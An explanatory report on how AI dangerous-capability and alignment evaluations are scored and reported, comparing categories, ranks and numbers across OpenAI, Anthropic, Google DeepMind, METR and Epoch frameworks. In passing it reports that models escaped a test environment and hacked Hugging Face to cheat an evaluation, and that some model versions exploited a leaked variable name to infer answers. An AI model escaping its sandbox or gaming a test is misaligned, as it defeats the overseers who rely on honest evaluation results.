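# Coarse and fine-grained scores in high-stakes judgments of AI capability and alignment

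## What is being scored, and what makes a score coarse or fine-grained?

Before AI developers release a new model, they test it for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm and for a tendency to misbehave on its own. Testers can report the results as a named class ("Critical"), a place on an ordered scale ("low risk", "4 out of 5") or a number, such as the share of test tasks the model solved. A score with few distinguishable levels is coarse, and a score with many is fine-grained. Developers use these scores to decide whether to release a model, who can use it and whether to continue training it, so it matters how much information a score leaves out.

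### Capability and alignment

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can discover and exploit flaws in software or give usable help with building a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to use its abilities to cause harm, for example whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A developer who wants to release such a model needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves well.

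A model's ability to cause harm can differ from its propensity to do so. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model may obediently help a malicious user, which makes it dangerous without being misaligned, while another may break rules in an attempt to be helpful. In *PropensityBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a propensity score of 2.2% under standard tests and its o4-mini 7.8%, but models with such low scores reached as much as 59.3% when the testers added pressure. Propensity had little relation to general capability. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which studied the criminal potential of language models in a simulated world, includes two Claude models that carried out individual steps almost equally well but differed widely in how prone they were to excessive harm. A model with a lower capability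 score is therefore not necessarily safer.

Both problems sometimes occur in one event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Doing this took considerable hacking ability, and nobody had asked the models to do it.

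### From a test result to a decision

Raw results are mostly counts and averages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model finished the attack in three of them and completed 22 steps on average. Someone still has to interpret those figures to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

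The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body that several leading developers belong to, describes common ways to make these assessments. Assessors may compare the new model with an older one that they already consider safe. They may check whether it removes a particular obstacle to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, often using expert performance as the standard. Or they may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference. According to the report, deciding what level of performance meaningfully lowers the barriers to causing harm is among the hardest parts of the work.

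OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 shows how test results lead to a judgment about capability level, and how that judgment affects decisions about safeguards and release. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*,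 2026). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which links such levels to safeguards, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The testers had success rates, the assessors turned these into a category, and the leadership had to decide what to do. An argument about coarse and fine-grained scores can concern any of these steps, and the level of detail that suits one step may not suit the next.

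### Three kinds of score and their arithmetic

The standard account of what one may do with a score comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a British scientific committee spent years arguing about whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and its members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that they disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, with different rules producing different scales. The scales differ in how far one can renumber everything without losing information. A statistic is legitimate for a scale if its meaning stays the same after such renumbering.

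A categorical score, which Stevens calls "nominal", places a model in a named class, such as "meets the Critical threshold". The labels are arbitrary as long as different classes have different ones, so the only permissible arithmetic is counting how many models fall in each class to see which is most common. OpenAI's levels are also ordered, with Critical above High. The same label can therefore serve as a category, when we ask whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, or as a rank, when we ask how high its level is.

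An ordinal score gives a place in an order whose steps need not be equal. Renumbering the grades without changing their order leaves medians and percentiles at the same grades, but it can change which model has the higher average. Suppose the grades are Low, Medium, High and Critical, and three assessors rate model A Low, Medium and Critical, and model B Medium, Medium and High. If the grades are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models average 2.33. If they are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 10, model A averages 4.33 and model B averages 2.33. If they are numbered 1, 5, 6 and 7, model A averages 4.33 and model B averages 5.33. The median is Medium for both models under all three numberings.

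A ranking of tasks by difficulty may not match the ranking that a model's results would produce. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, and solved none of the Elite ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three tiers, so it did slightly better as the labels got harder.

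Differences between continuous scores are meaningful, and Stevens distinguished two types of scale for such scores. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the steps are equal but the zero is set by convention, so replacing every value x with ax + b (where a is positive) loses no information. Means, standard deviations and differences are meaningful, but "twice as hot" is not. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as long" is meaningful, and the only rescaling that loses no information is multiplication by a positive constant.

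A success rate is a continuous measure of tasks solved, but as a measure of ability it may be little better than ordinal. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a type of hacking exercise, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The later score is 2.8 times as high, but that doesn't mean the later model had 2.8 times the hacking ability, as it would if the scores were a ratio scale of ability. Some challenges are harder than others, so going from 27% to 37% may take much less skill than going from 66% to 76%. Stevens similarly described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales.

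Statisticians have never fully accepted these rules. In 1993, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people were still applying the scheme without answering its early critics or considering decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results, and warned only that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. It seems sensible to treat the scheme as a list of things to check before averaging "4 out of 5" with "2 out of 5", rather than as a ban on doing so.

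### Resolution, precision and accuracy

People may call a score "precise" because it has many digits, because it comes out the same every time, or because it is right. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, has a separate term for each. The first is resolution, which JCGM's *4.14 resolution* defines as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. For a reporting scale, resolution amounts to the number of levels. A test with 100 tasks has 101 possible results, and a pass-or-fail verdict has two.

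JCGM's *2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar things agree under specified conditions. If a model takes the same 100-task test three times, the test is precise if the model solves 61, 62 and 63 tasks, but not if it solves 48, 62 and 75, although the resolution is the same in both cases. JCGM's *2.13 measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as how close a measurement is to the true value.

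Testers can estimate a score's precision by repeating the test, but not its accuracy, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Accuracy depends heavily on capability elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, extra training and computing to bring out everything a model can do. A team with clumsy prompts might get 62 three times running, a precise but inaccurate result, while a team with better tools gets 80 from the same model. Errors of this sort tend to make scores too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

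### Four quantities under one label

A scale that runs from Low to Critical could represent any of four things. The first is ability, meaning what the model can do. The second is the likelihood of harm, where likelihood means the judged probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. The third is the severity of the harm if it happens. Shevlane and colleagues, for instance, reserve the word "extreme" for damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The fourth is confidence, meaning how sound the assessor thinks the basis for a judgment is.

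Likelihood and confidence are easy to mix up. Two assessors might both put the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year at 5%, one after studying years of incident records and the other after an afternoon's thought. The first should be more confident in that estimate, even though the likelihood is the same. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an assessor is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking calibration requires many judgments with stated probabilities.

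Estimating how likely an attack is takes a lot more information than a model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists the number of people who might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success under real conditions. A model's 62% success rate on hacking tasks is therefore not the probability of any event outside the test.

News coverage can easily confuse capability with risk. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". This was a precaution about capability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented it as a prediction about risk, although the article quoted OpenAI's sentence further down. The article also described "critical" as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. The following September, Axios'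 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. The release must have looked reckless to anyone who had read the label as a verdict on risk. But the label rates what the model can do, so it is compatible with release. Whether the added protections are good enough has to be judged separately.

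Specialists make the same mistake. The Singapore Consensus reports that some developers can no longer rule out a "'high' level of risk" in cybersecurity, then explains the phrase by listing things a model might be able to do.

Confidence can also change while the label stays the same, and a reader who sees only the label will miss the change. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September it believed that Astra was at that level.

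### One result, three reports

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 62. The developer has set a capability threshold of 60 tasks, the level at which it has said in advance that it will require stronger safeguards. It also grades models from 1 to 5, with a 1 for fewer than 20 tasks, a 2 for 20 to 39, and so on up to a 5 for 80 or more.

| Form of report | What the reader sees | Results that would look the same | What the reader learns |
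|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "At or above the threshold" | 60 to 100 | Stronger safeguards are due |
| Rank | "4 out of 5" | 60 to 79 | The model is in the second-highest band |
| Number | "62 of 100" | 62 only | How many tasks the model solved |

A reader who is given only the category can act on it at once, without knowing anything about hacking tasks, but can't tell this model from one that solved 97. A reader given only the rank knows that higher ranks exist, but not that the result is right next to a threshold. A reader given the number, 62, can see that the model is two tasks from the threshold if the developer has published the threshold, but will otherwise find the score hard to act on.

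None of the three learns which tasks the developer chose, and 62 successes on tasks like Irregular's Easy tier would mean something very different from 62 on its Hard tier. They also don't learn how much effort went into elicitation, or how likely or severe any harm would be.

People who favour the number worry that a category loses information. The Frontier Model Forum observes that when a model is close to a threshold of concern, small improvements on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress towards it, and a category doesn't show that progress until the model crosses the threshold. Those who favour the category worry about false precision, or reporting a result in finer detail than the evidence supports. Musheno, in the CSIS primer, asks evaluators to disclose the limits of their tests and not to present surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk. An error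 range around the 62 would address part of that worry, but it would not help much if the testers had picked the wrong tasks or failed to bring out what the model can do.

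## How do AI developers and evaluators report dangerous capabilities today?

The leading AI developers mostly report dangerous capabilities as categories. Each company publishes a framework with one or more capability thresholds and, when it releases a model, announces which ones the model has reached. The test scores appear in a longer document, the system card. METR and Epoch AI, two research groups outside the companies, publish continuous measures without thresholds.

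### OpenAI's four levels become two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI planned to apply them separately to cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In cybersecurity, a model reached medium if it made attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time a key task took. It reached critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It wanted several levels so that it could anticipate threats and tailor its precautions to them.

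These were levels of risk, and each model was to get two scores in each area. One was for the model in its worst known form, for example after extra training for a particular misuse, and the other was for the model with safeguards added. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score risks on this scale, which was correct at the time.

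In April 2025 OpenAI removed the two lower levels from the framework because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is plausible, because the 2023 rules let OpenAI release models with either a low or a medium score. But OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for chemical and biological threats and the later o1 medium, so anyone following the ratings could see that the company's models were becoming more useful to a weapon-maker. Under the new system neither model would have a level, so the ratings would not show this change.

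*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) keeps "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments", called High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during its development.

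The same update changed what the labels mean, so a "critical" from 2023 is not equivalent to a "Critical" from 2026. Under the 2023 rules, good safeguards could lower a model's score from high to medium. Since 2025 the labels have covered only capability, so the model keeps its High rating. OpenAI assesses the safeguards in a separate report and decides whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also reworded the Critical cyber threshold to require that a model find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in all software projects, which is probably easier.

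### From a score to a level

OpenAI starts with automated tests, most of which are proxies for dangerous abilities that nobody can safely test directly. It sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. It can follow up with what it calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The internal advisory group then makes a "holistic" judgment based on all the evidence. A score above the indicative threshold is not conclusive, and the group can also discount a test it considers badly designed.

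The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how this works. Four tests bear on the Critical level, and all use laboratory data as a proxy for more dangerous design work. The table gives the best score OpenAI reported for any version of GPT-6 Astra, including versions trained not to refuse.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well virus shells package (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
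| Predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Predicting which bat viruses enter which mammals' cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus and its host evolve (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not given |

Astra missed all four thresholds. On the first test it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and on the second it closed a third of the gap between Sol's score and the threshold, but neither comparison affects the level.

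The numbers in the table have two or three decimal places, but the decision based on them depends on thresholds that are partly guesses. For the last three tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. With a different panel, the threshold for the protein test might have been 0.5 or 0.7.

A test can also measure something other than the intended capability. OpenAI has retired a protein-binding test on which Astra scored 0%, against an indicative threshold of 30%. The model was not supposed to know that each question had exactly one correct answer, but some intermediate versions inferred this from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true".

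Often the evidence does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This caution is sensible, since OpenAI regards any one attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. But it means that a High rating can mean either that OpenAI found that a model had crossed the threshold or that it could not rule this out, and only the verb shows which. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said that the company was "treating" Sol and two smaller models as High in cybersecurity and in biology. A month later OpenAI wrote, without that hedge, that it had "assessed" Sol at the High cyber threshold.

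### GPT-6 Astra, August to December 2026

When OpenAI made its announcement about Astra on 7 August, the tests were only a few days old and the company had reached its "cannot rule out" verdict the night before. A model can meet the Critical cyber threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

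Because of the verdict, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused some of the work on Astra. It moved work on the model into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and added protections for the model's weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy. It also extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response. Government agencies and safety organisations were also to test the model.

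OpenAI paused some work that summer for reasons other than the rating. It had stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, as it explained in September. An outsider who saw only the word "Critical" and the news of a pause could easily have attributed all of these pauses to the rating.

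The April 2025 framework was stricter than OpenAI's response in August. It required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, though the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, OpenAI paused some activities and continued others under tighter controls. Its stated practice is to treat a model as having reached a level when it cannot rule that out. The August response could still be defended by distinguishing "cannot rule out" from "has reached", so it is unclear which consequences of a Critical rating follow from "cannot rule out" and which require more evidence.

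By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached the threshold. Its evidence came from benchmarks, its own experts and Irregular, the outside testing company. The table combines figures from OpenAI's system card and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an overview of the launch.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | 78.5% |
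| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer flaws in the same engine | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, with no credit for partial progress | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 38% | 15% |

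Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative number here, because many of the flaws are old enough to have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built the second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra scored 39% on it. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The original benchmark gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, while OpenAI describes the newer results only as code-execution rates.

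Astra beat Sol on every test, which is strong evidence that it is better at hacking. The evidence for its absolute level, which the Critical threshold concerns, is much weaker because its scores range from 38% to 100% depending on the test. In discussing these cyber results, OpenAI gives no indicative thresholds like those it gives for biology, so readers cannot tell which scores, if any, would have kept the model below the Critical threshold.

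The expert assessments come closer to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but did not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In a second assessment, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user account, all within 12 hours.

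Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target it considered fully hardened. The "Critical" threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system. "Critical" may still be the right verdict, given how quickly Astra broke those two systems and how far a determined attacker might push it. But it was a judgment call, and readers can't tell from the label alone that the evidence was mixed.

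OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The system card also reports how often Astra misbehaved in alignment tests.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), and concluded that the result supports OpenAI's earlier Critical rating. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The conditions favoured the models: the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A model can meet the threshold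 for the Critical rating in either of two ways. OpenAI's experts had mostly gathered evidence for the first, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, while this test is closest to the second, an attack from start to finish.

### Astra and Sol on either side of a line

OpenAI also rates AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One of the tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI reported was below its indicative threshold for High. The company regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability, because it requires searching through a lot of information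 but no new infrastructure.

Two and a half months later OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. According to the system card, quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra is High for self-improvement, and it was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public.

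Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, credited OpenAI for acknowledging that Astra had reached the level "rather than dodging". But he doubted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they were ever really needed.

The two ratings do not show how far apart the models' scores were. Sol might have missed the level by a single debugging task or by a wide margin across the tests. On a test of 41 bugs, one more success raises a model's score by 2.4 percentage points, which could take it past an indicative threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the split without giving any scores, and its readers could reasonably have concluded that the two models differ in kind. Readers could make the opposite mistake about cybersecurity, where both models have the same rating although one may be a much better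 hacker.

The division is still useful for deciding which models get stronger security controls. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model's capability for self-improvement requires those controls only if it reaches High, so a yes-or-no answer is enough for that decision.

### Anthropic's safety levels and risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bases its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each ASL is a standard of protection, and a model that crosses a capability threshold needs a higher one. The label "ASL-3 protections" therefore describes how Anthropic guards a model, and only indirectly indicates what the model can do.

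In May 2025, more than a year before the Astra announcement, Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it could for every earlier model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the lower ASL-2 standard.

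Anthropic did not expect this uncertainty to last, but when it introduced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it still described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies with human participants would be more informative, but they take so long that a more capable model is usually out before they finish.

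A threshold works well if models jump past it, or if testers can measure precisely how close they are to it. If models approach it gradually and the tests are imprecise, a developer may spend a year or more unable to say which side its model is on, which is a serious problem for any system based on thresholds. A continuous score would show that the model was near the threshold, but it would not solve the problem by itself, because developers would be just as uncertain about what the score means for a real attempt to build a weapon.

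Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and states its conclusion in words. In November 2026 it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On an ordinal scale like this, "low" means less risk than "moderate", but two readers could attach very different probabilities to it.

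If Anthropic rated a model "low" and OpenAI rated an equally capable model "Critical", they could both be right, because Anthropic rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place and OpenAI rates what the model could do without them.

### Early warnings and risk tiers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company sets an alert threshold below such a level so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level.

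In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough on hacking tests to reach the alert threshold for the first cyber level, although Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the level itself. The company thought a revised version might reach it within a few months, and sped up its work on precautions.

An alert and a "cannot rule out" verdict can lead to similar precautions, but they mean different things. An alert means the assessors believe that the model is below the level and getting close. They may be confident of this, or very unsure because the tests were poor. "Cannot rule out" means the assessors are not sure that the model is below the level, and they might use it for a model that is well past the level. Proposals for extra warning levels, which would make such distinctions more visible, have to account for both the model's distance from the level and the assessors' uncertainty.

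Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, published a similar design in July 2025. Its framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The lines create three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, must add safeguards and control access in the yellow zone, and must suspend development or release in the red zone. The laboratory tested recent models from several developers that month and found none over a red line, but it placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier, so a model's ratings depend on what its developer chooses to rate as well as on what the model can do.

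The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, lets developers design their own risk scales. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define measurable risk tiers for its models. It must describe the tiers in terms of capabilities, though it may also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the scale has room for a more dangerous model.

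To meet this requirement, OpenAI's governance framework sets out three tiers. For cyber offence, Tier 2 closely follows the wording of High, and Tier 3 follows the wording of Critical almost exactly. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources or that help with known methods of attack. The code thus led OpenAI to bring back a bottom level much like those it had found no operational use for.

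The two OpenAI documents describe capabilities in similar terms but tie them to very different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework follows the law and sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control also mix capability with properties that are harder to classify. At Tier 2, a model performs long tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade many methods of detecting deception. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts and nobody can reliably monitor it. A model that excelled at the tasks but was easy to monitor would not clearly belong in either tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

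Each company defines its own tiers, so Tier 2 at one developer may not match Tier 2 at another. The code makes developers report in similar forms, but it doesn't make their results comparable.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known continuous measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a few seconds to many hours. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as the time people need increases. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%.

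The curve is logistic. If a model's horizon is h and a task takes people time t, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Its chance of success is then about 65% on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A second model with the same two-hour horizon but a β of 1.5 would reach 80% on tasks of about an hour, which makes it a considerably more reliable worker. The headline number is the same for both.

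The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work on its own. A model may take five minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Success half the time is a low standard for many jobs, though perhaps not for an attacker who can easily try again.

METR publishes a range with each estimate, and the ranges are wide. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it estimated 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% range from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, its first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that this measurement was extremely noisy because the model could complete nearly all the tasks. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%, and the upper end of the range becomes very high. Longer tasks would help, but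 METR has to pay people to complete them first.

The horizon is measured in time and has a natural zero, so one horizon can be twice another. But as with the success rates in hacking exercises, a score twice as high does not mean twice the ability. A model with a four-hour horizon can handle tasks that take people twice as long as the tasks a model with a two-hour horizon can handle, but nobody knows how much more dangerous that makes it.

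### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index addresses a different problem, which is that two models released a year apart may have few tests in common. Testers keep replacing benchmarks because they become too easy as models improve. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag exercises and another cyber test that it had used to assess High capability, because models had come too close to full marks.

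Epoch combines results from dozens of benchmarks with a method that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that have never taken the same test can then appear on one scale, if enough other models connect their tests.

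The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Stretching the scale would also leave them unchanged if Epoch adjusted the slopes to match. The index is therefore an interval scale in Stevens's sense, and Epoch has to fix the zero and the size of the unit by convention. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score is 23% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this does not mean it is 23% more capable.

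OpenAI has taken up the idea. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 system card includes a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". A general index helps show whether progress is speeding up, and an unexpected jump could be a reason to run more dangerous-capability tests. The index cannot replace those tests, because two models with the same index may differ widely in hacking or biology. An average over many subjects hides a model's uneven abilities, which OpenAI's separate ratings for each area show.

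### What a reader gets from each system

| System | Form | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Category | Which kind of safeguards the model needs | Distance from the line, and whether OpenAI established the level or only failed to rule it out |
| Anthropic's safety levels | Category | Which protections Anthropic applies | Whether the model really has the ability they guard against |
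| Anthropic's risk reports | Ordinal word | The company's view of the risk with safeguards in place | The probability behind the word |
| Google DeepMind's critical levels and alerts | Category with an early warning | Whether a model is approaching a level | How far it still has to go, and how good the tests are |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones | Ordinal | Which of three responses applies | Where in the zone the model is |
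| Tiers under the EU Code | Ordinal | Where a model falls on its developer's own scale | How that compares with another developer's tiers |
| METR's time horizon | Continuous, with a range | How long a task the model completes half the time | Reliability at higher standards, and ability outside the tested tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Continuous | General ability relative to other models | Any particular dangerous ability |

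## How much information is lost when a number is rounded to a category?

A category such as "High" doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold, but this matters little if the numbers behind the category were mostly noise. One way to measure the loss is to round a large set of numerical judgments and see how much less accurate they become. Forecasting is a good field for this because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

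### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters argued for more than half a century about how to grade their forecasts. Under many of the proposed schemes, a forecaster could get a better grade by "playing the system" than by reporting what they really expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered a solution for forecasts that come with a probability. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

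(f − o)²

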